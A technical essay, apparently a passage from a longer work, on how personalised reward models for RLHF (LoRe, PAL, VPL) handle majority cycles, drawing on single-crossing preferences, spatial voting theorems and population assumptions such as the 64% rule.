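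The profile in the table is also single-peaked, but two basis rewards don't guarantee that. If both basis rewards give B a score of 1 instead of 2, the same three users rank the responses ABC, ACB and CBA. Each response now comes last for one user, so the profile is no longer single-peaked. It is still single-crossing, and the majority ranking matches the middle user's, ACB, which puts B last instead of first.

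The model also puts users in the same order on every prompt, because the basis rewards vary with the prompt but a user's weight does not. This is a stronger restriction than requiring a single-crossing profile on each prompt separately. In a jury of 101 such models, of the kind that Freedman proposes, the juror with the 51st-highest weight would determine every pairwise majority, whether the candidates were answers about immigration or soup recipes. The other 100 jurors' weights would matter only in determining which juror is the median. People who are in the middle on immigration may well have extreme views on how long an answer should be, and a two-reward model cannot represent both.

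This result applies to jurors who always vote for the response they score higher. If a system instead drew each vote at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, a small jury could still produce a cycle by chance.

PAL-A has the same property when it uses two prototypes and f is linear. Chen and colleagues derive the key step in the 2025 paper, for their theorem on how many comparisons are needed. Subtracting two squared distances from the same ideal point cancels the squared ideal-point term, and what remains changes linearly with the user's weights. The property also follows from geometry. The ideal points lie on a straight segment, which a linear f keeps straight. The points equally far from two responses form a flat boundary, and the segment crosses it at most once.

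This does not make PAL-A a one-dimensional Euclidean model, because responses can lie off the line that contains the ideal points. A response far from that line can be near the bottom of everyone's ranking.

### Where the guarantee lapses

With three basis rewards, cycles become possible. If each basis reward ranks the responses as a different one of Condorcet's three voters does, then three users who each put all their weight on a different basis reward reproduce his cycle. The same can happen with three prototypes in PAL, or with two basis rewards if the weights may be negative. A model that can express a cycle may still fit a profile that has none.

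In PAL-A the guarantee can also fail with only two prototypes, because f is usually a small neural network rather than a linear map. The model averages the prototypes before applying f, so the straight segment of ideal points can become a curve that crosses the boundary between two responses more than once.

In the plane through three responses (as points in the new space), there is normally one point equally far from all of them. The boundaries between pairs of responses run through that point and divide the plane into six sectors, one for each ranking. Condorcet's three rankings occupy alternate sectors, so a curve that visits all three has to travel more than halfway round the central point, which a straight line never does. A gently bent curve may therefore break the single-crossing order without allowing a cycle among those three responses.

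Non-linearity elsewhere in the model is harmless. In LoRe and PAL-B, the networks that process prompts and responses can be arbitrarily complex, because the user's weights enter only at the last step, as multipliers. It also doesn't matter if PAL-B divides by the length of the user's vector to obtain a cosine, since this rescales all of a user's scores on a given prompt equally.

The term "low-rank" does not establish that the proof for two basis rewards applies, because it can describe different objects. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is also motivated by the scarcity of data per user, but its low-rank object is the matrix of changes to the reward model's internal parameters. Even at rank one, each user has a whole row of adjustable numbers, and the reward need not depend on them linearly, so the proof does not carry over to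 such a model.

### The ranks in use

Ryan and colleagues ran PAL-B with two prototypes (K = 2) on a benchmark of real people's choices, drawn from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, and 723 PRISM participants. Because K = 2, the fitted profiles were single-crossing by construction. PAL-B predicted between 54% and 61% of choices, depending on the dataset and the underlying language model. The benchmark is deliberately hard, as it leaves out comparisons on which several AI judges all agreed. Still, with accuracy this close to chance, the real profiles could easily not be single-crossing.

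In 2025, Chen and colleagues also used K = 2 on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Researchers had built this version of the dataset so that people differed along one line, the length of summary they preferred, with a majority favouring longer summaries and a minority favouring shorter ones. PAL reached 93% for users in the training data and 92% for new ones. This shows that PAL can find such a line when it exists, but it gives no evidence about whether people who answer freely would lie on one.

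The one-line result covers PAL-B at its usual setting and LoRe at the bottom of its range, but not the other settings reported. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) lists the official defaults as two prototypes for PAL, rank 8 for LoRe, and sixteen basis features for PReF, another personalised reward model. For each dataset, Bose and colleagues tested LoRe at ranks between 2 and 50 and chose the one that best predicted held-out choices. Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe on Community Alignment at ranks 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20.

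Predictive accuracy may give little help in choosing between these ranks. In 2024, Chen and colleagues fitted PAL-A to the original Reddit comparisons with every K from 1 to 10. Overall accuracy stayed between 61.25% and 61.45% and showed no upward trend as K increased. They suspect this is due to how the data were collected, since the annotators followed a rubric and the researchers who employed them dropped those who did not meet its standard. On such data, a model that gives everyone the same ranking predicts about as well as one that could represent a cycle.

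### What fitting does to a cycle

Suppose three people rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, and each honestly answers all three comparisons, giving nine answers in total. The table shows the most answers each kind of model can reproduce.

| Model | Rankings it can hold at once | Answers reproduced | Fitted majority relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One basis reward, simplex weights | 1 | 5 of 9 | a ranking |
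| One basis reward, signed weights | 2 | 7 of 9 | a ranking |
| Two basis rewards, simplex weights | 4 | 8 of 9 | a ranking |
| Three basis rewards, simplex weights | 6 | 9 of 9 | a cycle |

The two-reward model fits all but one answer, yet the cycle disappears. Each majority in Condorcet's profile is two to one, so changing a single vote reverses it. Each person sides with the majority on exactly the two pairs that are adjacent in their ranking. Reversing either pair flips the majority on it and breaks the cycle. With three people, there are six ways to do this.

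| Whose ranking changes | Pair reversed | New ranking | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (ABC) | A and B | BAC | BCA |
| Person 1 (ABC) | B and C | ACB | CAB |
| Person 2 (BCA) | B and C | CBA | CAB |
| Person 2 (BCA) | C and A | BAC | ABC |
| Person 3 (CAB) | C and A | ACB | ABC |
| Person 3 (CAB) | A and B | CBA | BCA |

Each response wins in two of the six repairs. All six get one answer out of nine wrong, so the error count does not favour any winner. If the model can choose its basis rewards freely, the training penalty does not favour any winner either. Relabelling the people and responses, and if necessary reversing every ranking, turns any repair into any other, so the lowest penalty the model can reach is the same for all six.

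Which response wins the tie depends on which one the model treats as the compromise between the other two. With the basis rewards from the earlier example, persons 1 and 2 fit exactly, at weights such as 0.9 and 0.4. No weight produces person 3's ranking, CAB. The closest substitute is CBA, at a weight such as 0.2, and B wins. Suppose instead that one basis reward scored C, A and B at 3, 2 and 0, and the other scored them at 0, 2 and 3. Persons 1 and 3 would then fit exactly, person 2 would come out as BAC instead of BCA, and A would win.

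In a deployed system, these three people's answers would have little effect on which response wins. The model learns its basis rewards from thousands of comparisons on other prompts, and it represents the three responses using a pretrained network. If those comparisons and the network don't settle the winner, the random starting values or one more answer from one person could. The system would then report a clear majority winner, and anyone who looked only at the fitted profile couldn't tell that the other two responses had an equal claim.

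A model can reproduce most of the answers and still lose the cycle. Eight out of nine is 89%, far above what PAL reached on the real comparisons from Reddit, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. In a larger population, the accuracy can be higher still. Suppose 300 people are split equally among the three rankings, so that A beats B by 200 votes to 100. A flexible model that assigned the ranking BAC to 51 of the ABC people would reproduce 849 of the 900 answers, or 94%. But in its fitted profile, B beats A by 151 to 149 and wins overall.

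Choosing the rank by accuracy does not reliably solve the problem, because cycles have little effect on accuracy. If one prompt in twenty divided users in Condorcet's way, moving from two basis rewards to three would correct at most one answer in nine on those prompts, raising overall accuracy by at most about 0.6 percentage points. When Eldagla and colleagues tuned their model, changing only the random starting values moved its validation accuracy by about three points.

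## What two or more dimensions allow and exclude

A model with two basis rewards and simplex weights avoids cycles because its users can be ordered along a line. Having few values per user is not enough to prevent cycles, which can occur when each user has two numbers and either can be negative.

In a two-dimensional example, responses A, B and C lie on a circle of radius 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Three users are represented by vectors of length 1 from the centre, pointing at 10, 130 and 250 degrees. A user's score for a response is the dot product of their vectors, the same multiply-and-add rule that gave Ana's and Ben's scores. Because every vector here has length 1, the score equals the cosine of the angle between the user's vector and the response's vector.

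| User's direction | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | −0.34 | −0.64 | ABC |
| 130° | −0.64 | 0.98 | −0.34 | BCA |
| 250° | −0.34 | −0.64 | 0.98 | CAB |

These are Condorcet's three rankings, so the majority relation is a cycle. The exact angles don't matter much, because each of the six possible rankings occupies a 60-degree slice of the circle. For example, any user pointing between 0 and 60 degrees ranks the responses ABC. If the three users pointed in random directions, they would produce a cycle 12 times in 216, or one time in 18, the same as if their rankings were drawn at random.

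The example also works for users who prefer nearer responses. A, B and C are equally far from the centre, so a higher dot product always means a shorter distance. *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* (Bulteau and Chen, 2022) gives coordinates for all six rankings around a single triangle, so every profile on three alternatives can be represented in the plane.

The dot-product cycle requires users whose arrows point in very different directions. If all the arrows lie within one half of the circle, we can sort the users by angle. The line that separates supporters of X from supporters of Y passes through the centre and crosses that half-circle at most once, so the profile is single-crossing. The arrows would all lie within one half if every user liked some common feature, such as accuracy, at least a little. Non-negative weights are a special case, because they confine the arrows to a quarter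 of the circle. With three numbers per user, a shared liking is no longer enough to rule out a cycle, since three basis rewards can produce one even with simplex weights.

### Plott's condition

Political scientists met this problem when they began to treat policies as points in a space, with one dimension for taxes, say, and another for defence. They let the alternatives be all the points in the space and asked when one of them is a Condorcet winner. Charles Plott answered the question in 1967. As McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, restate his theorem, it has three assumptions:

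- Each person's utility changes smoothly across the space.
- The number of people is finite.
- At most one person's ideal point lies exactly at the proposed winner.

Under these assumptions, no nearby point beats the proposed winner if and only if everyone else can form pairs whose members want to move in exactly opposite directions.

Suppose five people each prefer points nearer to their own ideal point. Otto's ideal point is (0, 0), Pia's is (2, 0), Quinn's is (−1, 0), Rosa's is (0, 1) and Sam's is (0, −3). Pia's and Quinn's points lie on opposite sides of Otto's, and so do Rosa's and Sam's. Any move away from Otto's point pleases at most one member of each pair, so Otto's point beats every other point by at least three votes to two. The distances from Otto's point don't matter, so the result would be the same if Sam's ideal point were (0, −30).

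Now move Sam one unit sideways, to (1, −3).

| Result | Votes for the winner | Votes for the loser |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.1) beats (0, 0) | Pia, Rosa, Sam | Otto, Quinn |
| (0, 0.3) beats (0.4, 0.1) | Otto, Quinn, Rosa | Pia, Sam |
| (0, 0) beats (0, 0.3) | Otto, Pia, Quinn, Sam | Rosa |

Otto's point has lost its status, no other point has gained it, and these three points form a cycle. Otto's point would have lost its status if Sam had moved sideways by any amount.

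McKelvey and colleagues extended the theorem to populations large enough to treat as continuous. If people prefer nearer points, a point can then be a Condorcet winner, or even just unbeaten, only if every cone that starts from it contains the same share of people as the opposite cone. They expect this symmetry to be rare in practice, although some common modelling assumptions about populations produce it exactly. They also show that Plott's third assumption matters. If two of five people share an ideal point and the other three surround it, that point wins without any pairing, because a rival would need the votes of all three others. This exception can easily arise in fitted models, since strong penalties pull many users to nearly the same place.

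The domain restrictions that prevent majority cycles on a line help little in two or more dimensions. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, examined the conditions theorists had proposed in the previous decade to rule out cycles. He showed that when preferences over several dimensions are smooth and convex, those conditions fail if tastes differ even modestly.

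Other voting rules can't satisfy all of Arrow's conditions either. Border (1984), in *An impossibility theorem for spatial models*, considered only preferences based on Euclidean distance and found that any method of ranking the alternatives that respects unanimity and independence must still be a dictatorship. *Arrow's Theorem in Spatial Environments* reports that Arrow's impossibility holds in several dimensions, whereas on a one-dimensional continuum, majority voting with an odd number of people is consistent exactly when each person's preference has a single peak, in a suitably strict sense.

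### McKelvey's theorem and its limits

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if people prefer points nearer their own ideal and no point is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Cycles therefore extend throughout the space. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, reached a similar conclusion for almost all pairs of points under much weaker assumptions, namely that utilities are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. The chain can even end at a point that everyone likes less than some other available one.

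*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains the geometry. For an odd number of people with ideal points in a plane, a median line is a line with no more than half of those points on either side. A proposal off a median line loses to every point on the straight path between it and its mirror image in that line. If all median lines meet at one point, reflection never changes the distance from that point, so no winning proposal can lie further out than the proposal it beats. If they don't all meet at one point, a chair can choose one line after another so that the winning proposals move outwards.

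How quickly outcomes can drift depends on the size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. If the yolk has radius r, every median line passes within r of its centre, so reflecting a point across one of these lines moves it at most 2r further from the centre. With a radius of 0.01, a chair would need at least 50 successive votes to move the outcome one unit outwards.

The popular reading of McKelvey's theorem, that whoever sets the agenda can get anything, therefore holds only if the chair knows everyone's preferences and can introduce any number of proposals in any order. People must also vote sincerely, even between proposals they can barely tell apart. Feld and colleagues point out that Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally brings in the status quo at the last vote, so the chair can get only something that beats the status quo directly.

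The theorem also doesn't establish how often cycles occur among a short list of options. It concerns a space in which every point is available, whereas a jury of reward models might vote on four candidate answers. By the reflection argument, an answer can't beat another that is more than 2r nearer to the centre of the yolk. If the candidates' distances from that centre all differ by more than 2r, the majority ranks them by closeness to it, so there is no cycle. A cycle therefore requires at least two candidates whose distances differ by 2r or less. How often that happens depends on the people and on how the system generates its candidates.

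The 1976 theorem also does not apply directly to dot-product scores, because a user in such a model has a favourite direction but no ideal point. In two dimensions, majority voting produces no cycles if all users' favourite directions lie in one half-circle.

### Two-dimensional majority relations

Some models give each alternative a vector and compute the group's verdict on each pair from those vectors, without representing individuals. In the two-dimensional version, X beats Y if Y is less than half a circle counterclockwise from X. The responses at 0, 120 and 240 degrees again form a cycle.

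The model can be written as a matrix whose entry for X against Y is positive when X beats Y and is the negative of the entry for Y against X. When each alternative is described by two numbers, this matrix has rank at most two. Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) showed in *A Theory of Tournament Representations* that a majority relation without ties, called a tournament, can arise this way exactly when it is locally transitive. A tournament is locally transitive if, for every alternative, there is no cycle among the alternatives it beats and none among the alternatives that beat it.

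The only pattern that violates this condition is a three-way cycle together with a fourth alternative that beats all three or loses to all three. The vectors of a three-way cycle surround the centre, so they cannot all lie within half a turn counterclockwise of a fourth vector. Of the 64 possible majority relations on four alternatives, 16 contain this pattern and the other 48 fit in two dimensions.

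A Condorcet winner beats every other alternative, so under local transitivity the others contain no cycle, and the whole relation is a ranking. A rank-two model can therefore represent a complete ranking or a cycle without a Condorcet winner, but it can't represent a Condorcet winner above a cycle of other alternatives.

Users with two-dimensional embeddings can produce that pattern. Suppose we add a response D at the centre of the circle in the opening example. Every user gives D a score of 0, below their favourite and above the other two responses. D then beats each of A, B and C by two votes to one, while A, B and C still form a cycle. Each user and response is described by two numbers, but the majority relation does not have rank two. Anyone who calls preferences "two-dimensional" therefore needs to specify whether they mean individuals' preferences or the group's pairwise results.

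The difference also affects how hard it is to compute a group ranking. The Kemeny rule deals with cycles by choosing the ranking that disagrees least often with people's pairwise preferences. Elkind and colleagues report that finding this ranking is NP-hard when individuals are two-dimensional in the nearness sense, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Sorting is enough to find it when the group's results have rank two.

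Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, proved this for a version that accounts for how strongly the group prefers one item to another. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that X beats Y to the probability that Y beats X. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds are the difference between two scores. This is a special case of rank two in which all the vectors lie on one side of a line through the centre, so they cannot form a cycle. Other rank-two tables can contain cycles. Their algorithm, CloseSort, adds a vector that makes the total zero, sorts all the vectors by angle and starts the list just after the added one. It returns the most likely ranking whether or not the underlying preferences contain a cycle, so the ranking does not show that the preferences are consistent.

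They tested CloseSort on Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chatbots, with 63 systems and ten judges, all of them language models. They built 3,600 profiles, each from one judge's scores for seven systems of similar ability on five questions, and treated each question as a voter.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Profiles with a majority cycle | 1,249 of 3,600 (34.7%) |
| Share of the squared log-odds that the best rank-two approximation kept | 89.2% |
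| Cyclic profiles that were still cyclic in the approximation | 103 of 1,249 |
| Profiles that became cyclic only in the approximation | 15 |

The approximation kept most of the numerical content of the tables, but it removed the cycles from 92% of the cyclic profiles. Rank two can easily express cycles. When Liu and colleagues generated 5,120 random rank-two populations with 14 items each, 99.88% contained one. More likely, the cycles disappeared because the best approximation keeps the largest pattern in a table, which in these data was close to a single ranking from best to worst. A model that can express cycles may therefore lose nearly all of them in fitting.

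It is harder to tell whether losing the cycles was a mistake. Five questions are a small sample, and the systems in each profile were closely matched, so many of the cycles could be noise that a good model should remove. The 34.7% is also not an estimate of how often people's preferences form cycles, because the judges were language models and the "voters" were questions.

### Disagreement that does not fit

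A few dimensions leave room for cycles but rule out many other patterns of preferences. Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004) proved in *Euclidean preferences* that min(n, m − 1) dimensions are always enough for n people and m alternatives. People with identical rankings can share a point, so n only needs to count the different rankings.

Each half of this result has a simple construction. If there are few people, each person gets a separate axis and sits far out along it. Each alternative's coordinate on that axis is minus its place in the person's ranking. From far away, the person's distance to an alternative depends almost entirely on that coordinate, so better-ranked alternatives are nearer. If there are few alternatives, they can all sit at equal distances from one another, at the corners of a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. Then, for every possible ranking, a person at some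 point near the middle would have the alternatives in that order, from nearest to farthest.

With fewer dimensions, some profiles no longer fit. The standard example extends Condorcet's pattern to k people and k alternatives, with each person's ranking starting one place further along the same cycle. For k = 4, the rankings are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Bogomolnaia and Laslier showed that such a pattern needs at least k − 1 dimensions, so Condorcet's three rankings do not fit on a line and these four do not fit in a plane.

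A drawing can show why the four-person case cannot occur in a plane. In that case, exactly one person dissents from each of the preferences A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. Any four points in a plane can be split into two groups that meet, because either two connecting lines cross or one point lies in the triangle (or on the segment) formed by others. For each of the four preferences, at least one group has no dissenter, so that whole group lies on one side of the straight boundary between the two options. An extra person placed where the groups meet would lie on the same side and share the preference. This person would then prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, which is impossible for someone who ranks by distance. The argument also covers dot-product scores, because their boundaries are straight too.

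For very small groups, two dimensions can represent a surprisingly wide range of preferences. Bulteau and Chen used a computer to find positions in the plane for 12,693,241 profiles of three people and seven alternatives, and it succeeded for every one. With eight alternatives, some profiles of three people cannot be represented in the plane.

When many people rank many alternatives, an embedding with few dimensions soon cannot represent all the rankings they might have. If ten responses have fixed positions in the plane, then for each of the 45 pairs, a line separates the people who prefer one response from those who prefer the other. These lines divide the plane into at most 916 regions, and everyone within a region has the same ranking. The same kind of count gives the limits in other dimensions.

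| Dimensions | Most rankings of ten responses that can coexist | Share of all 3,628,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 916 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 10,366 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 342,964 | 9% |
| 8 | 3,265,920 | 90% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

Eight dimensions therefore hardly restrict how ten responses can be ranked, while two restrict it severely. For fifty responses, two dimensions allow at most 731,326 of the roughly 3 × 10^64 possible rankings.

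### Random profiles and real ones

Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, estimated what share of all profiles these limits exclude. No efficient test is known for whether a profile fits in a given number of dimensions above one, so they calculated how often a random profile contains the circular pattern. This gives a minimum for the share excluded, since profiles can fail to fit for other reasons. If 100 people rank ten responses at random, the formula gives at least a 99.7% chance that the profile does not fit in two dimensions. This minimum approaches 100% as the number of people grows.

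In eight dimensions, the same formula gives practically zero for those 100 people, because the pattern then needs ten particular rankings of all ten responses, and a random group of that size will almost never contain them all. So the finding that almost all random profiles are excluded holds when the number of dimensions is small compared with both the number of people and the number of alternatives, which is not true of every model an engineer might call low-dimensional.

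Excluding a ranking matters more when the closest ranking the model can express is further from it, so Thorburn and colleagues also derived a minimum error. They imagine fitting the best possible model to a profile, then drawing one new ranking at random and comparing it with the closest ranking the model can express. In some cases, the two must disagree on at least 7% of all pairs on average, which is about three of the 45 pairs for ten responses. A model that gets a similar share of answers wrong can erase a majority cycle, as the 300-person example showed.

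The error bound assumes that the original profile contains at least as many different rankings as the space allows. Ten responses in two dimensions allow up to 916 rankings, which a large annotation project could supply. In five dimensions they allow up to 342,964, which is more than the number of annotators in most projects.

Both results also assume impartial culture, meaning that each person's ranking is drawn at random, with all rankings equally likely. This is unrealistic, since most users probably prefer a correct and polite answer to a wrong and insulting one, and every such agreement removes rankings that the model would otherwise have to accommodate. Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how a more realistic distribution would change their bounds. A developer therefore can't use their work to determine how much of the actual disagreement among users a small space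 leaves out, only how much conceivable disagreement it does.

### Other ways to measure distance

Straight-line distance belongs to a family of measures called p-norms, where it is the case p = 2. The family also includes city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis, and the largest difference on any single axis. *Real Preferences Under Arbitrary Norms* shows that min(n, m − 1) dimensions are enough for every p-norm, not just straight-line distance. For measures outside the family, Zeitlin and Coupette prove only that any two rankings fit in the plane, and they leave the general case as a conjecture.

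These results give a sufficient number of dimensions, which may be more than necessary. The drawing argument against the four-person pattern works only if boundaries are straight, and under most other distance measures they curve. A different measure might therefore fit some profiles into fewer dimensions, much as PAL's non-linear map can bend its line of users.

A model's practical capacity can be well below its theoretical capacity, because the proofs can place people at positions that are hard to learn. For the construction that gives each person an axis, Zeitlin and Coupette calculate how far out people must be placed for it to work on every profile. With ordinary distance, ten people and fifty responses, the required distance is more than 11,244 units, although the responses' coordinates run only from −1 to −50. As p approaches 1, this distance grows exponentially in 1/(p − 1). Particular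 profiles may need much less, but training that penalises large vectors would be unlikely to find such extreme positions.

A model with as few as two dimensions can exclude most possible rankings and still allow majority cycles, such as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In two dimensions, ten responses with fixed positions allow at most 916 rankings. Yet any three of those responses that don't lie on one line can still be ranked in all six ways, and when there are no ties, every majority cycle includes a cycle of just three alternatives. So unless the responses all lie on one line, the small number of dimensions is not enough to explain why a fitted profile has no cycles.

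## Population assumptions that remove cycles in any dimension

Majority cycles can occur in two or more dimensions, but an assumption about how users are distributed over the space can rule them out. The usual assumption is a normal distribution centered on an average user. If scores are also linear in the users' weights, the majority agrees with that average user on every pair of responses.

### The majority follows the mean user

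Let x and y be the feature vectors of two responses, and let δ = x − y. A user with weight vector w scores the responses at w·x and w·y, so the user prefers x when w·δ is positive. Suppose the users' weight vectors follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely each weight varies and how the weights vary together.

The gap w·δ is a weighted sum of jointly normal numbers, so across users it is itself normal, with mean μ·δ and variance δᵀΣδ. A normal quantity is positive with probability Φ(mean ÷ standard deviation), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Therefore

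share of users who prefer x to y = Φ( μ·δ / √(δᵀΣδ) ).

Φ(0) is one half and Φ is increasing, so the share exceeds one half exactly when μ·δ is positive, which is when a user with average weights prefers x. This holds for every pair, so the majority relation is the mean user's ranking and cannot contain a cycle. The proof works in any number of dimensions, and the covariance affects only the size of the majorities.

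In a two-dimensional example, responses A, B and C lie on a circle of radius 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Users' two weights vary independently around means of 0.2 and 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean user scores A at 0.20, B at −0.01 and C at −0.19. Across users, the gap in scores between any two responses has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73.

| Pair | Mean user's gap | Gap ÷ 1.73 | Share preferring the first |
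|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.21 | 0.12 | 54.9% |
| B over C | 0.17 | 0.10 | 54.0% |
| A over C | 0.39 | 0.22 | 58.8% |

These users disagree a great deal. The most common ranking, ABC, is held by 21% of them, and the least common, CBA, by 13%. Half the users hold one of Condorcet's three rankings, but ABC is common enough to prevent a cycle. Doubling the spread of the weights would cut A's majority over B to 52.5%.

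The population only has to be symmetric about μ, not bell-shaped. Symmetry means that users at w are as common as users at the mirror-image point 2μ − w. The gaps of a user and their mirror image add up to 2μ·δ. If that sum is positive, at least one of the two prefers x, so y cannot beat x. Averaging everyone's weights therefore gives the same ranking as a majority vote when the population is symmetric. Symmetry would thus justify the averaged voter in a system built on the Moral Machine survey of self-driving-car dilemmas.

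### Three groups bring the cycle back

Now suppose the users form three equal groups centred at 30, 150 and 270 degrees on the same circle. The centres have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Within each group, the two weights vary independently and normally with standard deviation σ. The average gaps between A and B in the three groups are 0.87, −1.73 and 0.87, so the share of users who prefer A to B is the average of Φ(0.5/σ), Φ(−1/σ) and Φ(0.5/σ). By symmetry, the shares who prefer B to C and C to A are the same.

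| Spread within each group (σ) | Size of all three majorities in the cycle |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 1 | 51% |

At a spread of 1, the groups overlap so much that the users form a single cloud, densest in the middle, yet the majority relation is still a cycle.

Modelling any of these populations as one normal distribution with the correct mean and covariance would remove the cycle. The three centres average to the origin, so the mean user is indifferent between all responses and the formula gives 50% for every pair. In practice, the estimated mean would differ slightly from the origin, and that error would determine the winner.

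A cycle requires a more complicated division than two opposing camps. If the camps are equal in size and spread, they mirror each other, so the population is symmetric. If one is larger and its members all agree, its ranking is the majority ranking.

A symmetric population can also produce a cycle when only some of its members vote. If 101 jurors are drawn at random from the population in the first table, their majorities form a cycle about 2% of the time. With 1,001 jurors, they almost never do. If the mean user were exactly indifferent, all six rankings in this example would be equally common, and the chance of a cycle would approach 8.8% rather than zero as the jury grew. The majorities in such a cycle are narrow, since sampling 1,001 people moves a vote share by only about 1.6 percentage points.

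### Symmetric electorates in political theory

Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich studied the corresponding problem for ideal points in 1972. Their central condition is that some point m is a median in all directions, meaning that every flat boundary through m has at least half the people on it or to one side, and at least half on it or to the other. The majority relation then ranks alternatives by their distance from m. This is because, if x is nearer to m than y is, m lies on x's side of the boundary midway between x and y, which separates their supporters. A parallel boundary through m has at least half the people on it or on the side away from y, and all of them prefer x.

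Symmetry guarantees such a median, but Plott's weaker condition, that opponents can be paired, is enough. In the five-person example, the majority therefore ranks any list of options as Otto does until Sam moves sideways.

Grandmont (1978), in *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule*, extended the reasoning beyond distances to preferences indexed by points in a space of personal characteristics. His condition is that when two people agree, anyone located between them agrees too. If one person is the median in every direction, that person's ranking is the majority ranking. Linear scores satisfy the condition because an in-between person's score gap between two options is a weighted average of the other two people's gaps, so it is positive when both of theirs are. To test a learned model for this condition, one can take two users who both prefer x to y and check whether the model predicts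 that a user halfway between them prefers y.

In *The General Irrelevance of the General Impossibility Theorem* (1967), economist Gordon Tullock imagined many voters spread evenly over a two-dimensional space. According to Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*, he accepted that cycles could exist but argued that they would generally be confined to part of the space. McKelvey's later theorem, in which cycles extend throughout the space, seems to contradict this.

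The size of the yolk largely reconciles the two results. For 1,001 people sampled from a standard normal population, the median in any direction has a standard error of about 0.04, so all the median lines pass close to the centre and the yolk is small. A short list of options can then produce a cycle only if two of them are almost equally far from the centre. Tullock's conclusion is therefore sound for large, roughly symmetric electorates choosing among a few distinct options. It doesn't hold for the three-group population, where adding voters makes the cycle more certain.

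### The 64% rule

Lopsided populations need not have a median in all directions. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, showed that the mean voter can still play a similar role if a challenger needs more than a simple majority. Their 64% result has two main conditions:

- Each person's utility is linear in their characteristics, apart from a term that is the same for everyone. Dot-product scores qualify, and so does squared distance from an ideal point.
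- The characteristics have a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. Normal distributions, exponential distributions and even spreads over a convex region all qualify. Well-separated clusters do not.

Under these conditions, the mean voter's favourite cannot lose to any alternative under a 64% rule. The proof uses a theorem of Prékopa and Borell to show that every flat boundary through the mean leaves at least 1/e of the population, or 36.8%, on each side. The people who prefer a challenger to the mean voter's favourite all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the mean voter is not among them. They therefore make up at most 1 − 1/e of the population, or 63.2%, which is rounded up to 64% in the rule's name.

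An exponential distribution on a line reaches this limit, since 63.2% of people lie below the mean. For people spread evenly over a convex region in d dimensions, the limit is 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d, which is 50% on a line, 55.6% in two dimensions and 61.4% in ten. Caplin and Nalebuff's earlier paper, *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), required the density itself to be concave, which excludes the normal distribution.

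Without a population assumption, the majority needed to guarantee an unbeaten alternative grows with the number of dimensions. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that, with convex preferences in d dimensions, it must be at least d/(d + 1), which is two-thirds in two dimensions and 91% in ten. For log-concave populations, 64% is enough in any number of dimensions.

The theorem implies that any majority above 63.2% agrees with the mean user. The mean user's ranking has no cycle, so every majority cycle must contain at least one majority of 63.2% or less. The theorem does not rule out such cycles. In the three-group population with a spread of 0.25, all three majorities in the cycle are 65%, so no log-concave population with linear scores could produce that cycle.

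### Learned models with normal users

The best-known personalised reward model that assumes users are normally distributed is variational preference learning, or VPL. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each user by a latent vector z. An encoder network computes a mean and variance for z from a few of the user's comparisons, and a decoder network computes a response's score from z and the response's embedding. Training balances accurate prediction against a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far each user's distribution for z is from the normal distribution assumed for the population.

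VPL falls outside the theorem because its decoder is non-linear. Even a single normally distributed number per user can then produce Condorcet's cycle. Cutting the bell curve at −0.43 and 0.43 puts a third of the users in each part. A flexible decoder can assign the ranking ABC to the left third, BCA to the middle and CAB to the right. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The users who prefer A to B are at both ends of the line, which violates Grandmont's betweenness condition. A trained decoder might not assign rankings this way, but the normal assumption does not prevent it.

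The penalty also doesn't force the fitted users to follow a bell curve. In the language experiments, Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 on Pets, a synthetic dataset about animals, and to zero on UltraFeedback-P, where simulated users judge responses by different qualities. At zero, the assumed population has no effect on the fitted users, and those on UltraFeedback-P formed clusters that matched their simulated types. The normal distribution matters more when a developer generates artificial users from it, as Poddar and colleagues do to train policies in simulated control tasks. A jury drawn that way would come from an exactly normal population, but the decoder could still produce a cycle in its majority preferences.

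A VPL model may also show no cycles because it has stopped distinguishing users. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports this failure, called posterior collapse, on complex text data. When Kim and Kim reversed every choice a user had made and ran the encoder again, a collapsed model's encoder output barely changed, so the user and their exact opposite received nearly the same description.

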